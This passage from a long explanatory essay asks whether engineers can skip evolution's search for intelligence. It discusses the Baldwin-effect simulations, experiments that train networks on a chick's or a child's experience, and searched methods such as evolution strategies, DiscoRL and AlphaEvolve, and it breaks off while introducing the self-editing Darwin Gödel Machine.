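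He finds the more recent history encouraging. *Homo sapiens* evolved only a few hundred thousand years ago, and he sees no evidence that the human brain uses any fundamental principle that a mouse's brain lacks. He therefore thinks that engineers who could match a mouse might be close to matching a person. Most of the difficulty would then lie in the part of evolution's search that we share with mice.

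### Twenty genes and one right setting

Evolution did not have to find a finished brain if learning could complete a partial one. The psychologist James Mark Baldwin suggested in 1896 that learning could guide evolution in this way, even though parents do not pass on what they have learned. Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, tested the idea, now known as the Baldwin effect, with a deliberately extreme simulation. Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014), in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*, later repeated it and described the details:

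1. Each organism has a network with 20 possible connections and one gene for each. A gene can be 1, which makes the connection, 0, which leaves it out, or ?, which leaves the choice to learning.
2. Only one of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible settings works, say the one with all 20 connections present. Every other setting is useless, so 19 right choices are no better than none.
3. The population starts with 1,000 organisms. On average, a quarter of their genes are 1, a quarter are 0 and half are ?.
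4. In its lifetime, each organism tries up to 1,000 random settings of its ? connections, and stops if it finds the working one. An organism with even one 0 can never succeed.
5. An organism that succeeds after g tries has a fitness of 1 + 19 × (1,000 − g)/1,000. One that fails has a fitness of 1.
6. Fitter organisms are more likely to mate. Each child takes the first part of its genes from one parent and the rest from the other, and its ? genes come without the settings that the parents learned.

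Without learning, 1,000 random organisms would include one with the right genes about once in 1,000 generations. Learning would also achieve little without useful genetic differences. If all 20 genes were ? in every organism, about one organism per generation would find the right setting by chance, but its children would be no more likely to find it than any others.

In the mixed population, an organism with ten 1s and ten ?s has only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible settings, so it has about a 62% chance of finding the right one. Averaged over all possible starting genes, the chance that at least one of the first 1,000 organisms succeeds is about 43%. An organism that succeeds on try 500 has a fitness of 10.5 and is about ten times as likely to mate as one that fails.

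Selection can then gradually replace the ?s with correct genes, because each replacement raises average fitness. An organism with eight ?s needs about 256 tries and has an average fitness of about 15. With five ?s, it needs about 32 tries and its fitness is about 19.4. The maximum is 20, so replacing the last five adds very little, which is why many ?s remained in the population. *How to Shift Bias* reports an average fitness of about 11.6 after 50 generations, compared with an expected value of about 1 without learning.

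Santos and colleagues showed that evolution can solve Hinton and Nowlan's problem without learning. Hinton and Nowlan had reported that it never did, and thought that mating would break up the right set of genes even if it appeared. But an organism with the full set mates about 20 times as often as the others, and each child has about a 1 in 19 chance of inheriting it, so the set spreads on average. In 14 of 100 runs with 1,000 organisms that couldn't learn, the set took over the population within 150 generations. With about 10,000 organisms, success was almost certain.

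The simulation therefore shows that tries within a lifetime can replace some of the organisms, not that learning makes an impossible search possible. The learning population could make up to a million tries per generation, and Santos and colleagues found that 100,000 organisms without learning did about as well, which makes one extra organism worth about ten tries. Learning saves resources if ten tries use much less than one organism's life does. The result also depends on the numbers Hinton and Nowlan chose. With 30 genes and still only 1,000 tries per organism, even an unlimited population of learners would take more than 1,000 generations.

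It is unclear how often this happens in nature. Santos and colleagues knew of no convincing case of the full Baldwin effect, in which a learned trait later becomes inborn. *The revival of the Baldwin Effect* (2017) notes that studies of the simulation mostly tracked how common each gene variant became and neglected the probability that the learned trait would become fixed. Houghton (2024), in *Cooperation as well as learning*, obtained a similar effect with cooperation, so learning is not the only thing that can create a slope for evolution to climb. Hinton and Nowlan themselves said the effect is of little interest if evolution already has smooth slopes without it.

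Human designers can use the same shortcut, as Turing proposed with his child's mind, and leave to learning whatever they don't know.

### Inherited drives and learned contents

Hinton and Nowlan point out that learning helps in the simulation only because an organism can already recognise the right setting when it finds it. In a real animal, some inherited part of the brain must signal that food is good or that a fall is bad.

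Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, bases his account of the brain on this division. In his series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, he estimates that more than 90% of the brain, including the cortex and the cerebellum, "learns from scratch", meaning that its contents start out random or empty, even if its learning rule and layout are elaborate. He calls this part the Learning Subsystem. The rest is the Steering Subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and the brainstem and supplies drives and inborn reactions. *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* summarises his view that these inherited mechanisms ultimately underlie all human motivation, including kindness to others.

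Byrnes and Zador seem to disagree about how much is inborn, but part of the difference is in how they use words. Zador counts the layout of the cortex as inherited, and Byrnes can agree while still calling its contents learned. A mouse's flight from a looming shadow could also come from the Steering Subsystem. Byrnes and Zador do differ over whether the cortex itself starts with useful knowledge of particular things, such as faces. The monkeys raised without seeing faces don't settle this, because their preference could come from either the cortex or the Steering Subsystem.

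In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes applies the distinction to engineering. When a machine learns to play Pac-Man, a learning algorithm edits the program that plays the game, much as natural selection edited the brain. Byrnes nonetheless expects people to write a brain-like learning algorithm themselves, rather than find one by running an automatic outer search. In his view, the programmers take evolution's place, and training the AI corresponds to learning within one lifetime.

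An outer loop takes so much computation that there is good reason to avoid one. By Cotra's figure for a human upbringing, testing a million candidate learners for a full lifetime each would take about 2,000 times as much computation as xAI used to train Grok 4. But people can do without this search only if they understand learning well enough to write a suitable algorithm and can choose suitable drives.

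An animal's drives could be harder to copy than its learning rule. *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, an essay in Asterisk, describes its writer's 2016 proposal that evolution built many specific cost functions into the brain (a cost function, or loss, is what training reduces). Each might train a different part of the cortex to learn what the animal needs. If there are many of them, and selection tuned each one, an engineer who copied only the cortex's learning rule would still lack much of what evolution supplied. Drives can also have effects that nobody would predict from their origins. A taste for sweetness helped our ancestors find nourishing food, and it now leads people to buy ice cream.

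### Copying how brains develop

Some researchers think artificial systems have no real substitute for what evolution contributes. *Complex computation from developmental priors* argues that conventional AI does not capture how inborn behaviour arises, because it needs so many training examples, and that attempts to evolve networks have not yet produced a systematic way to find powerful ones. Zador went further in 2019, arguing that what people call general intelligence is a special set of human abilities, and that only a machine structured like a brain can match it.

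That now looks too strong for language, since Yandex's model and others like it hold conversations without brain-like wiring. It is also hard to reconcile with his own suggestion that training a network does the work of both evolution and learning. What people write reflects their evolved abilities, so a model that learns from it may pick up some of what evolution gave them. The argument is more plausible for bodies and movement, because there is no written record of what lets a colt walk.

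People who accept the argument don't have to repeat evolution from the beginning. Zador's main example of a useful shortcut is the convolutional network, whose designers took inspiration from the visual cortex. Other projects search for one part of the inheritance and design the rest. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning*, evolved a learning rule. In the standard version of such a rule, the change in a connection's weight is

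m × (A·x·y + B·x + C·y + D),

where x and y are the activities of the two neurons it joins, m is a signal that turns learning up or down, and A to D are fixed numbers. Giving every connection its own four numbers would take 40,000 of them to join 100 neurons to another 100. Wang and colleagues built the numbers from properties of single neurons, which needs only 800. An evolutionary search over about 1,300 numbers then produced networks that started each life with random connections and learned their way around unfamiliar mazes. In very difficult mazes, they did better than a more conventional memory network with over 20,000 such numbers.

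Fehrman, Morra and Naumann (2026), in *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development*, evolved wiring programs for simulated brains that grow. Each program takes the positions of two neurons and the animal's age, and outputs the strength of the connection between the neurons. The simulated animals had to turn with moving stripes or swim towards a light. Programs evolved on only the youngest or only the oldest brain generally failed at other ages, but programs scored at just three ages usually also worked at the ages in between. The researchers set when and where each neuron appeared, so evolution had to find only the wiring.

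The study also suggests that engineers have an easier problem than evolution in one way, because they can finish a machine before switching it on. A young fish has to see and swim while its brain is still growing, so selection had to find designs that work at every stage.

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) collects further proposals, with the aim of making AI safer. One is to train machines on a sequence of challenges like those our ancestors faced. Another is to work out the brain's cost functions from behaviour, comparisons between species and artificial networks trained on similar tasks. If this succeeded, engineers could obtain the drives without inventing them or repeating evolution's search. Mineault and colleagues, who again include Zador, acknowledge that many of the proposals are at an early stage.

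Neuroscientists can also look directly at the brain's wiring. In 2019, Zador pointed to a project to map every connection in a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, and the teams behind it published their main results in 2025. Such a map lets engineers study circuitry that evolution helped shape without repeating the search, but it comes from an adult mouse that has already learned a great deal. To copy what the mouse inherited, engineers would have to separate the effects of its genes from those of its experience, and then work out which details matter.

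## Experiments that train machines on an infant's experience

Researchers can separate the effects of genes and experience by giving a machine an infant's experience without the infant's inheritance. They train a machine that has a general learning rule on only what a young animal or child sees and hears, then test it on something the infant can do. If the machine succeeds, the capacity did not require any inherited structure beyond what the researchers built in. The infant may still use such structure, because the machine may have learned the ability in a different way.

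A failure is harder to interpret because the learning rule may be too weak, the recordings may be missing something the infant experienced, or the infant may have started with useful structure that the machine lacked. To find the cause, researchers have to change one of these and keep the others fixed. For example, if a new rule succeeds on the same recordings, the data were good enough and the old rule was too weak.

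### Chicks raised with one object

Newborn chicks provide the closest match between an animal's data and a machine's. Justin Wood of Indiana University hatched 35 chicks in darkness and raised each one alone in a chamber with screens on two walls. For the first week, the only object each chick could see was a virtual one that turned back and forth through 60° every six seconds. Chicks become attached to such an object, a process called imprinting, so Wood could test recognition without rewards. In the second week, he showed the familiar object on one screen and a new one on the other, and counted a trial as correct if the chick spent more time with the familiar object. The chicks recognised it from the original range of views and from 11 new ones, even when the change in view altered the image more than a change of object would have.

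In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the chambers in a video-game engine. They moved a simulated agent around inside and recorded 10,000 images from its viewpoint for each of four versions of the experiment. Networks trained on these images, without labels, also learned to recognise the object from different views. Those that learned by treating images close together in time as related tended to succeed and fail on the same views as the chicks.

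Some of these were convolutional networks, whose bias towards finding the same patterns all over an image might have given them an advantage. Pandey, Wood and Wood had already tested transformers, a type of network that starts without that bias, in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023). Trained on 80,000 images, the transformers did as well as the chicks or better.

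At ten images a second, 80,000 images amount to about 2.2 hours of looking. A chick that kept its eyes open for a week would see about 6 million images at that rate, so the transformers were trained on roughly 1% as many. But training went through the images 100 times, for 8 million viewings. The transformers therefore needed less new visual experience than the chicks had, though not obviously less processing.

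The networks also had an easier test. To get answers from a transformer, the researchers added a simple classifier, trained it on labelled images of both objects from 11 of the 12 ranges of view, and tested it on the twelfth. The chicks had seen only one object from one range, without labels. The classifier alone doesn't explain the networks' scores, which were higher after training on more of the chick-like images. Still, the experiment is better evidence that the images contain enough information to learn from than that the networks would behave like chicks. A chick also inherits an urge to stay near a familiar object, and the classifier trained on labels takes the place of that urge.

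In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, researchers raised each chick with a single object, either one with surfaces or a line drawing. The chicks recognised objects with surfaces but failed with line drawings. Whatever chicks inherit for vision therefore works only with the right kind of experience.

### Words from 61 hours of one child's life

Nobody can control or record everything a child sees. *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video covers about 1% of the child's waking hours in that period and provided 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances.

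Their network turned each frame and each utterance into a list of numbers, and training made the two lists similar when the frame and the utterance occurred together. For one frame, let s₁ be its similarity to the words that someone actually said at that moment, and let s₂ to s_N be its similarities to other utterances. This kind of training, called contrastive learning, reduces

loss = −log [ e^(s₁/τ) / (e^(s₁/τ) + e^(s₂/τ) + … + e^(s_N/τ)) ],

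where τ is a setting that controls how sharply the loss responds to differences. Suppose there are four utterances and τ is 0.2. If all four similarities are equal, the fraction is 0.25 and the loss is 1.39. If the right utterance scores 0.8 and the others 0.2, the fraction is 0.87 and the loss falls to 0.14. The rule contains nothing specific to words or objects.

Vong and colleagues tested the network by giving it a word and four pictures to choose from, so guessing would score 25%. One test used frames from the child's own videos and the other used photographs of objects on a white background.

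| Network | 22 concepts in the child's videos | 64 kinds of object in new photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the child's recordings | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| Same, with frames and utterances shuffled | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| Same, with random, untrained vision | 38.0% | 23.4% |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned web images | 66.7% | 99.4% |

The network trained on the shuffled version saw the same frames and words but learned almost nothing, so the original network's knowledge came from which words and sights occurred together. This is good evidence that a network with a simple learning rule can start to learn words from a small part of one child's life. Brenden Lake, the senior researcher, told Scientific American that today's models could generalise meaningfully from less input than they get.

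The second test, which used new photographs, suggests that claim is optimistic. The network had almost matched CLIP on images from the child's own surroundings, but on the new photographs its margin above chance was less than half as large, while CLIP was nearly perfect. It had learned much more about this child's toys and rooms than about toys and rooms in general. Some of the failure arose because words such as "pizza" and "tricycle" occurred only three times in the training data. The network also confused "hand" with sand, because people mostly mentioned the child's hands when the child was playing in sand. And it learned from still frames, which contain little information about the meanings of verbs.

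Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, extended the work to three children, using automatic transcription to obtain seven times as much data. The approach worked for all three, though accuracy varied. Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues (2026), in *Objects Before Words*, instead gave the network a designed bias toward dividing scenes into objects and following each one over time. Many psychologists consider this ability inborn, but adding the bias raised accuracy on a version of the home test by only 2.6 percentage points.

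### Seeing well enough to learn words

An experiment with many more hours of video helps show what the word learners lack. In *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026) used 2,441 hours from 48 children and separated learning to see from learning words. They took existing vision networks, trained without labels on about 1.7 billion internet images, and used the same method to train others only on video from the children's cameras. They then froze each network and trained only the part that connects it to words, always on the children's data.

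The best model with internet-trained vision chose the right picture 81.6% of the time. Models with vision learned from the children's videos did better than chance but scored far lower. The test used photographs, which might have favored the internet-trained networks, so Frank and colleagues made another test from children's videos. The internet-trained networks scored higher on that test too.

So the simple rule for learning words works fairly well once the learner can see well, and the children's videos contain enough information for it to work. How children come to see so well remains unexplained. They might inherit part of the ability, learn it with a better rule, or get experience that a head camera misses. Frank and colleagues accept that the visual knowledge could be learned or partly inherited.

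Most of the useful information came from a few utterances. A commercial AI model classified only about 10% of them as referring to something visible in the matching frame. Training on those alone raised the best score to 88.8%, and removing them lowered it substantially. A child who could tell when a speaker was naming something in view would therefore have a great advantage. Toddlers pay close attention to what a speaker is looking at, and those who are more sensitive to such cues tend to learn words faster.

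Children's progress also differs from the models'. By their first birthday, children have been awake for about 4,000 hours, more than the whole dataset contains, but they recognise few of the test words. In their second year they improve much faster than the models do. Frank and colleagues speculate that this may be because memory, attention and social understanding are developing at the same time.

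### A better training goal for the same videos

Networks can learn a considerable but limited amount about vision from a child's videos. In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, Orhan and Lake (2023) trained networks on 194 hours of video from one child. They then added simple classifiers trained on labelled examples and compared performance on nine tasks with that of a network trained on all of ImageNet. The child-trained network averaged about 70% of the ImageNet network's performance, while an untrained network averaged 19%. A network trained on a random tenth of ImageNet, roughly 128,000 photographs, also reached about 70%, although the child's videos supplied some 3.5 million frames. This kind of network evidently learns much less from a frame of home video than from one of ImageNet's varied photographs.

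Without labels, the child-trained network grouped dogs with dogs and vehicles with vehicles. But it relied more on the background than the ImageNet network did. A related network that filled in the missing half of a picture got colours and rough outlines right but couldn't draw convincing legs on a dog. Results for two other children were similar. Orhan and Lake leave open whether more video would solve these problems or the learner needs a stronger bias towards objects.

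More recent work suggests that the learning rule was part of the problem. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) gave a network two frames of video a fraction of a second apart. It received all of the first frame but only 10% of the second, in scattered patches, and had to predict the rest. To do this well, it had to use the first frame to work out how things looked and the patches to work out how they had moved.

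After training, the researchers could obtain answers without any labelled examples. To find the outline of a cup, they:

1. Changed the input so that one small patch of the cup appeared to move.
2. Compared the network's prediction with and without the change.
3. Marked every part of the picture that was predicted to move along with the patch.

After training on 868 hours of video from 34 children, Aw and colleagues' network was over 90% accurate at judging which of two points was farther away. It was close to 100% accurate on most kinds of simple physical event, such as what happens to an object when a hand moves its support. It did about as well on most tasks with only 132 hours from a single child. V-JEPA2, a leading alternative method, did not reach that level on physical events when trained on the children's videos. Hiding equal amounts of both frames also made Aw and colleagues' network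 substantially worse. Since the videos were the same, the differences came from how the networks learned and how the researchers read out the answers.

This is encouraging for design, because people found a better training goal by reasoning about what it would force a network to learn. It is weaker support for the idea that a general learning rule is enough on its own. The researchers themselves wrote the procedures for finding the cup and for depth and motion, and performance dropped on every task when they replaced these with a simpler method. They call their position "architectural nativism", meaning that the learner starts with an architecture, a learning rule and some short procedures but no stored knowledge of objects. They suggest that evolution could have wired similar procedures into the brain, and that these would be short enough to pass through the genomic bottleneck.

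The network still doesn't learn what anything is called or group objects into named categories. It also sees only two frames at a time, so unlike Wood's chicks, it can't remember an object that has gone out of sight.

### Language from 100 million words

For language, the gap in data is easier to measure. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) notes that children can acquire a language from fewer than 100 million words. Yandex's model trained on 17.5 trillion tokens, roughly 100,000 times as much. In the BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, researchers try to close this gap by training language models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder category.

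More than 30 teams entered the first round. The winners used LTG-BERT, an improved version of an older design that learns by filling in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. On the challenge's tests, their models beat some that had trained on trillions of words. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes the main tests as measures of syntax, so this result provides little evidence about general knowledge or the ability to hold a conversation.

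Later gains came mainly from changing the training goal. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), the 2025 winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word category adjusted which words it hid as training went on. Other strong entries combined filling in blanks with predicting the next word, or hid varying amounts of the text, using a method related to those behind image generators. These methods may help because hiding different words each time turns the same sentence into several exercises, which matters more when there are few sentences.

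These improvements came from ordinary research, without a search on evolution's scale, but they are less informative about children. A network that fills in blanks can use the words that come after a gap, whereas a child hears speech in order. Entrants can also go through the text ten times and use as much computation as they like, so a model can make up for a shortage of words with more processing. The 2025 challenge ranked language tasks and similarity to human behaviour separately, which is sensible because a method can improve one without the other. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a fourth round that adds Dutch and Chinese, which will help show whether the successful methods depend on English.

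### The same answers for different reasons

A machine that matches an animal's scores may still work quite differently. For several years, networks that were better at recognising objects were also better at predicting the activity of neurons in a monkey's visual cortex. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found that this stopped once networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet. At that point the best networks explained roughly half of the variation in the neurons' responses, and more accurate networks explained less.

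Linsley and colleagues tested hundreds of networks from a public collection. On a version of ImageNet that people were also tested on, 111 networks scored within the human range and four scored above it. One of those four, from 2023, predicted neurons' responses no better than a small network from 2019. The researchers asked people to mark the parts of a picture that helped them recognise an object, and compared these with the parts that influenced each network. The most accurate networks often relied on backgrounds or even watermarks. Success at a task therefore doesn't show that engineers have reproduced the biological capacity.

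An engineer can reply that this doesn't matter if the machine recognises objects as reliably as a monkey does. This seems right, since the argument from past success is about abilities and not about copying brains. But a machine may differ from the brain because it has learned a shortcut, such as relying on a watermark, so a difference is a reason to check whether the machine still works when the situation changes.

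The difference isn't inevitable in neural networks. When Linsley and colleagues trained networks to rely on the same parts of a picture as people do, the networks got better at predicting the activity of the monkeys' neurons. Linsley and colleagues recommend training on data closer to what animals experience, and Aw and colleagues' results fit this advice fairly well. Their network, trained on children's videos, predicted activity in the higher visual areas almost as well as the same network trained on more varied video. It lost about 2%, while V-JEPA2 lost about 10%.

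### What the recordings leave out

In all of the child studies, the network learns from video shaped by someone else's movements. A baby can push a box aside to see what is behind it, but a network trained on a recording sees behind the box only if the child in the video moves it. Orhan and Lake think a learner that could choose what to look at might do better, in which case their experiment underestimates what can be learned from an infant's experience. The recordings also provide some of the benefits of exploration, because the child wearing the camera had already turned towards interesting things. A machine placed in the same house with no idea where to look would have a harder task. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) sets out a version of the chick experiment for machines that control their own movements and have built-in motivation to explore,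 which would directly test whether active exploration helps.

The samples are narrow too. Many of the families in Frank and colleagues' dataset have high incomes, and most of the video comes from inside their homes. Chicks, unlike human babies, can walk on their first day, so they may inherit more complete visual skills. Even if birds and mammals process what they see with similar circuits, as Wood's group argues, a result about chicks may not hold for children.

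Researchers also supply knowledge that no infant receives. Transcripts mark where each word begins and ends. Many vision methods train a network on recoloured or differently cropped copies of an image, which teaches it that these changes don't affect what an object is. Frank and colleagues used labelled pictures of 117 other kinds of object to decide which version of the network saved during training to keep. Even gradient descent may be an unfair advantage, since nobody knows how a brain could carry it out in a network with many layers.

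The researchers' largest contribution may be choosing what the machine learns. Rothschild (2026) argues in *The New Associationism* that the main advances in AI depended on people finding ways to turn very different problems into ones for which data could supply precise corrections. Matching words to frames and predicting a mostly hidden frame are both examples. An infant has no researcher to choose such a goal, so its brain must inherit one or develop one from something else it inherits. Aw and colleagues point out that search could also discover the structure they built in by hand, as evolution may have done.

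## Experiments that compare designed methods with searched ones

Computers can now search for learning rules, network layouts and whole algorithms that people would otherwise have to design. Researchers can therefore ask what search has found that people had not, and how much computation it took.

### Why gradients are usually cheaper

To compute the gradient of a network's score on a batch of examples, a computer makes one pass forwards through the network and one backwards. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward one, so the total is about the same as running the network three times. For a network with a million weights, the result is a million numbers, one for each weight.

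A method that uses only scores could test the weights one at a time. It would run the network once unchanged and then once for each weight, with that weight slightly raised. Getting the same million numbers this way would take 1,000,001 runs, or about 333,000 times as much computation.

Changing all the weights at once takes fewer runs but provides less information. Evolution strategies, a family of search methods that dates from the 1960s, make N copies of a network and add small random numbers to the weights of each copy. They score the copies and move the original weights towards the changes that did well. For a network with n weights, one such step achieves roughly

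N / (N + n)

of the improvement from a gradient step, if both steps are the best possible size and the score is about equally sensitive to every weight. With 30 copies and a million weights, that is 0.003%. At that rate, it takes about 33,000 generations to match one gradient step, which is a million runs again.

Wang and colleagues, who evolved learning rules for mazes, accept that evolution strategies are typically less efficient than gradient-based training when every training example comes with the right answer. But they think evolution strategies could be more efficient when a learner receives only occasional rewards.

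### Thirty copies for billions of weights

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used evolution strategies to adjust every weight in language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, although the estimate above implies that the method should be hopeless for such models. They used only 30 copies of the model per generation, whereas earlier projects had used 10,000 or more for networks with at most a few million weights.

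Gradient descent had already trained these models on text. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned them, which means training a finished model further for a particular task. Their main task was a number puzzle called Countdown. To make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3, for example, one can write 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Each generation had four steps:

1. Make 30 copies of the model and add a small random number to every weight in each copy.
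2. Let each copy attempt the puzzles, and record its reward.
3. Rescale the 30 rewards so that their average is 0 and their standard deviation is 1. Call the rescaled reward of copy i Zᵢ.
4. Replace the original weights w with w + α × (1/30) × Σ Zᵢεᵢ, where εᵢ lists the random numbers for copy i and α controls the size of the step.

A copy that does worse than average has a negative Z, so the weights move away from its changes.

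Qiu and colleagues compared this with PPO and GRPO, two standard methods of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Both estimate a gradient from the model's attempts. The table gives the percentage of puzzles that each of five of the seven models solved.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Best reinforcement-learning result | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
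| Qwen, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Llama, 1 billion | 0.4 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Evolution strategies did best on all seven models, and every method had the same number of attempts at the puzzles. The researchers tuned the reinforcement-learning settings separately for each model but used the same settings for all the evolutionary runs.

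Qiu and colleagues suggest that so few copies may be enough because fine-tuning has a low intrinsic dimension, meaning that only a small number of independent directions of change matter. In 2021, Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to about 90% of its full performance on one task by adjusting only 200 numbers, each of which shifted many weights together. If only d directions affect the score, the fraction above becomes N/(N + d), which does not depend on the total number of weights. With N = 30 copies and a hypothetical d of 300, each step achieves about 9% of what a gradient step would, whether the model has a million weights or 8 billion.

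Gradients also have less of an advantage in this task because a Countdown answer is right or wrong as a whole, so there is no exact gradient to follow. Reinforcement learning has to estimate one from answers that vary randomly at every token, and the estimate gets noisier as answers get longer. Evolution strategies randomly change the weights once for each copy of the model, which then answers consistently. Qiu and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis and say it still needs direct evidence.

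In this experiment, search beat a designed method with the same data, which comes close to meeting the fourth test for a counter-case. But reinforcement learning also improved every model, so designed methods could make progress on the puzzle too. The search also started from weights that gradient descent had already set. A network with random weights probably has far more directions that matter, and the result is not evidence that 30 copies could train a language model from scratch.

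### Searching for layouts and learning methods

In the late 2010s, many researchers automated the choice of a neural network's layout, a practice known as neural architecture search. In 2019, Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar compared a leading search method with random search, which tries layouts picked at random from the same options and keeps the best. Random search did at least as well on a language benchmark and an image benchmark. This suggests that much of the success came from the people who had chosen the options.

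In 2020, Esteban Real and colleagues at Google gave a search much less to start from. Their system, AutoML-Zero, evolved short programs from basic mathematical operations, with no instructions about neural networks. It produced a two-layer network that learned by gradient descent. On small image tasks, it then found other techniques researchers already used, such as averaging a network's weights over the course of training.

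AutoML-Zero is good evidence that evolutionary-style search can find a learning method from simple parts, but not that it finds methods people would miss. The method it found also makes further search over individual weights unnecessary.

### A learning rule found by machine

A reinforcement-learning algorithm specifies what an agent should predict, such as how much reward an action will bring, and how to change its weights after each experience. People normally write these rules and refine them over years. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) describes a program that learned the rules instead. The program learned them only in toy environments, but agents that used them could also learn Atari video games reasonably well.

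A much larger version appeared in the journal Nature in 2025. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, describe how their team at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found a rule they call DiscoRL:

1. A neural network, called the meta-network, starts with random weights. It receives an agent's predictions and rewards and defines the loss that the agent will reduce.
2. A large population of agents learns by this rule, each in its own environment.
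3. The computer measures how well the agents do and calculates a meta-gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight of the meta-network would affect their performance.
4. It adjusts the meta-network and repeats the process.

The agents also made predictions whose meaning was determined by the rule and not assigned by a person. Some came to indicate upcoming large rewards, and others came to indicate how undecided the agent would soon be about its actions.

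The team discovered one version of the rule, Disco57, using 57 Atari games, and tested it on two collections of games it had not used for discovery. It then added those collections to the training environments to make Disco103, and tested both versions on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. The rules beat the best human-designed algorithms on some benchmarks and were competitive on others. They also worked for agents with many more parameters than the agents used in discovery, and they improved as the team added more varied environments.

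This is the clearest case so far of a machine designing a better way to learn than people have. It supports the idea of an outer loop, but this outer loop used gradients rather than evolutionary-style search. If people cannot write a good enough learning rule themselves, gradient descent may still find one without anything like natural selection.

The method needs a lot of memory, because calculating a meta-gradient involves tracking how each change to the rule affects an agent's later learning. The team needed several special techniques to fit that calculation into the available memory. Evolution strategies avoid the problem, since they need only the final score. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, describe a severe lack of comparisons between ways of learning such rules, so it is still hard to say which needs fewer computing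 resources.

### Forty-eight multiplications

AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, evolves computer programs (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). It picks a promising program from a database and gives it to a language model, along with some earlier programs and their scores. The model suggests an edit. AlphaEvolve then runs the edited program, scores it with a function the user has written, and stores it if it looks promising. The database keeps a variety of programs as well as the best ones.

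The system's best-known result concerns the multiplication of matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices the way students learn it takes 64 multiplications of single numbers. In 1969, Volker Strassen published a method that needs only 49. AlphaEvolve led to one that needs 48 and works for complex numbers, which include the ordinary ones. Some older methods use fewer than 49 too, but nobody can apply them repeatedly to the blocks of a larger matrix, and large matrices are where the savings add up. For two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the new method applies six times over, and

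(48/49)⁶ ≈ 0.88,

so it needs about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for methods like the 48-multiplication one, rather than evolving the method itself. It started from a standard gradient-based program that people had supplied. Over 15 rounds of changes, the language models altered how the program chose its starting numbers, added random noise to help it explore, and penalised numbers far from a whole or half number. The researchers had asked for near-whole numbers in the instructions. The improved program then used gradient descent to find the 48-multiplication method.

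The 48-multiplication method was new, and researchers had failed to find one for 56 years. AlphaEvolve beat the best known result on 14 of the matrix sizes that the team tried. It also worked on more than 50 other problems in mathematics, where it matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. Some of the improvements were tiny, such as lowering a bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

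These results don't clearly pass the fourth test, because nobody gave people and AlphaEvolve the same resources. Earlier attempts at the matrix problem also included computer searches, so AlphaEvolve beat other searches as well as human designers. A faster way to multiply matrices is also a single useful result rather than a capacity that works across many situations.

AlphaEvolve's search needed far fewer trials than natural selection. Thousands of suggestions from language models were enough, while FunSearch, an earlier system from the same laboratory, needed millions. But each trial can take a lot of computing. Novikov and colleagues consider about 100 hours per program feasible, and at that rate a thousand programs would take 100,000 hours. To reduce the total, AlphaEvolve can try each program on easy tests first and discard the weak ones early.

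Others have since built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its open-source system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems and, with equal budgets, beat two other open systems on six of nine. These results only compare searches with each other, so they don't show what a team of people could have done with the same money.

*Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* describes how Google DeepMind also used AlphaEvolve to find new learning rules for games with hidden information. One of them, VAD-CFR, outperformed leading human-designed methods. It is a variant of regret minimisation, an existing approach in which a player learns from how much better its other options would have done.

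### An agent that edits its own code

A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading, writing and running programs. The tools and instructions around the model are a program too, so a coding agent can try to improve them. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a search on this idea in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice for nearly all changes, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead.

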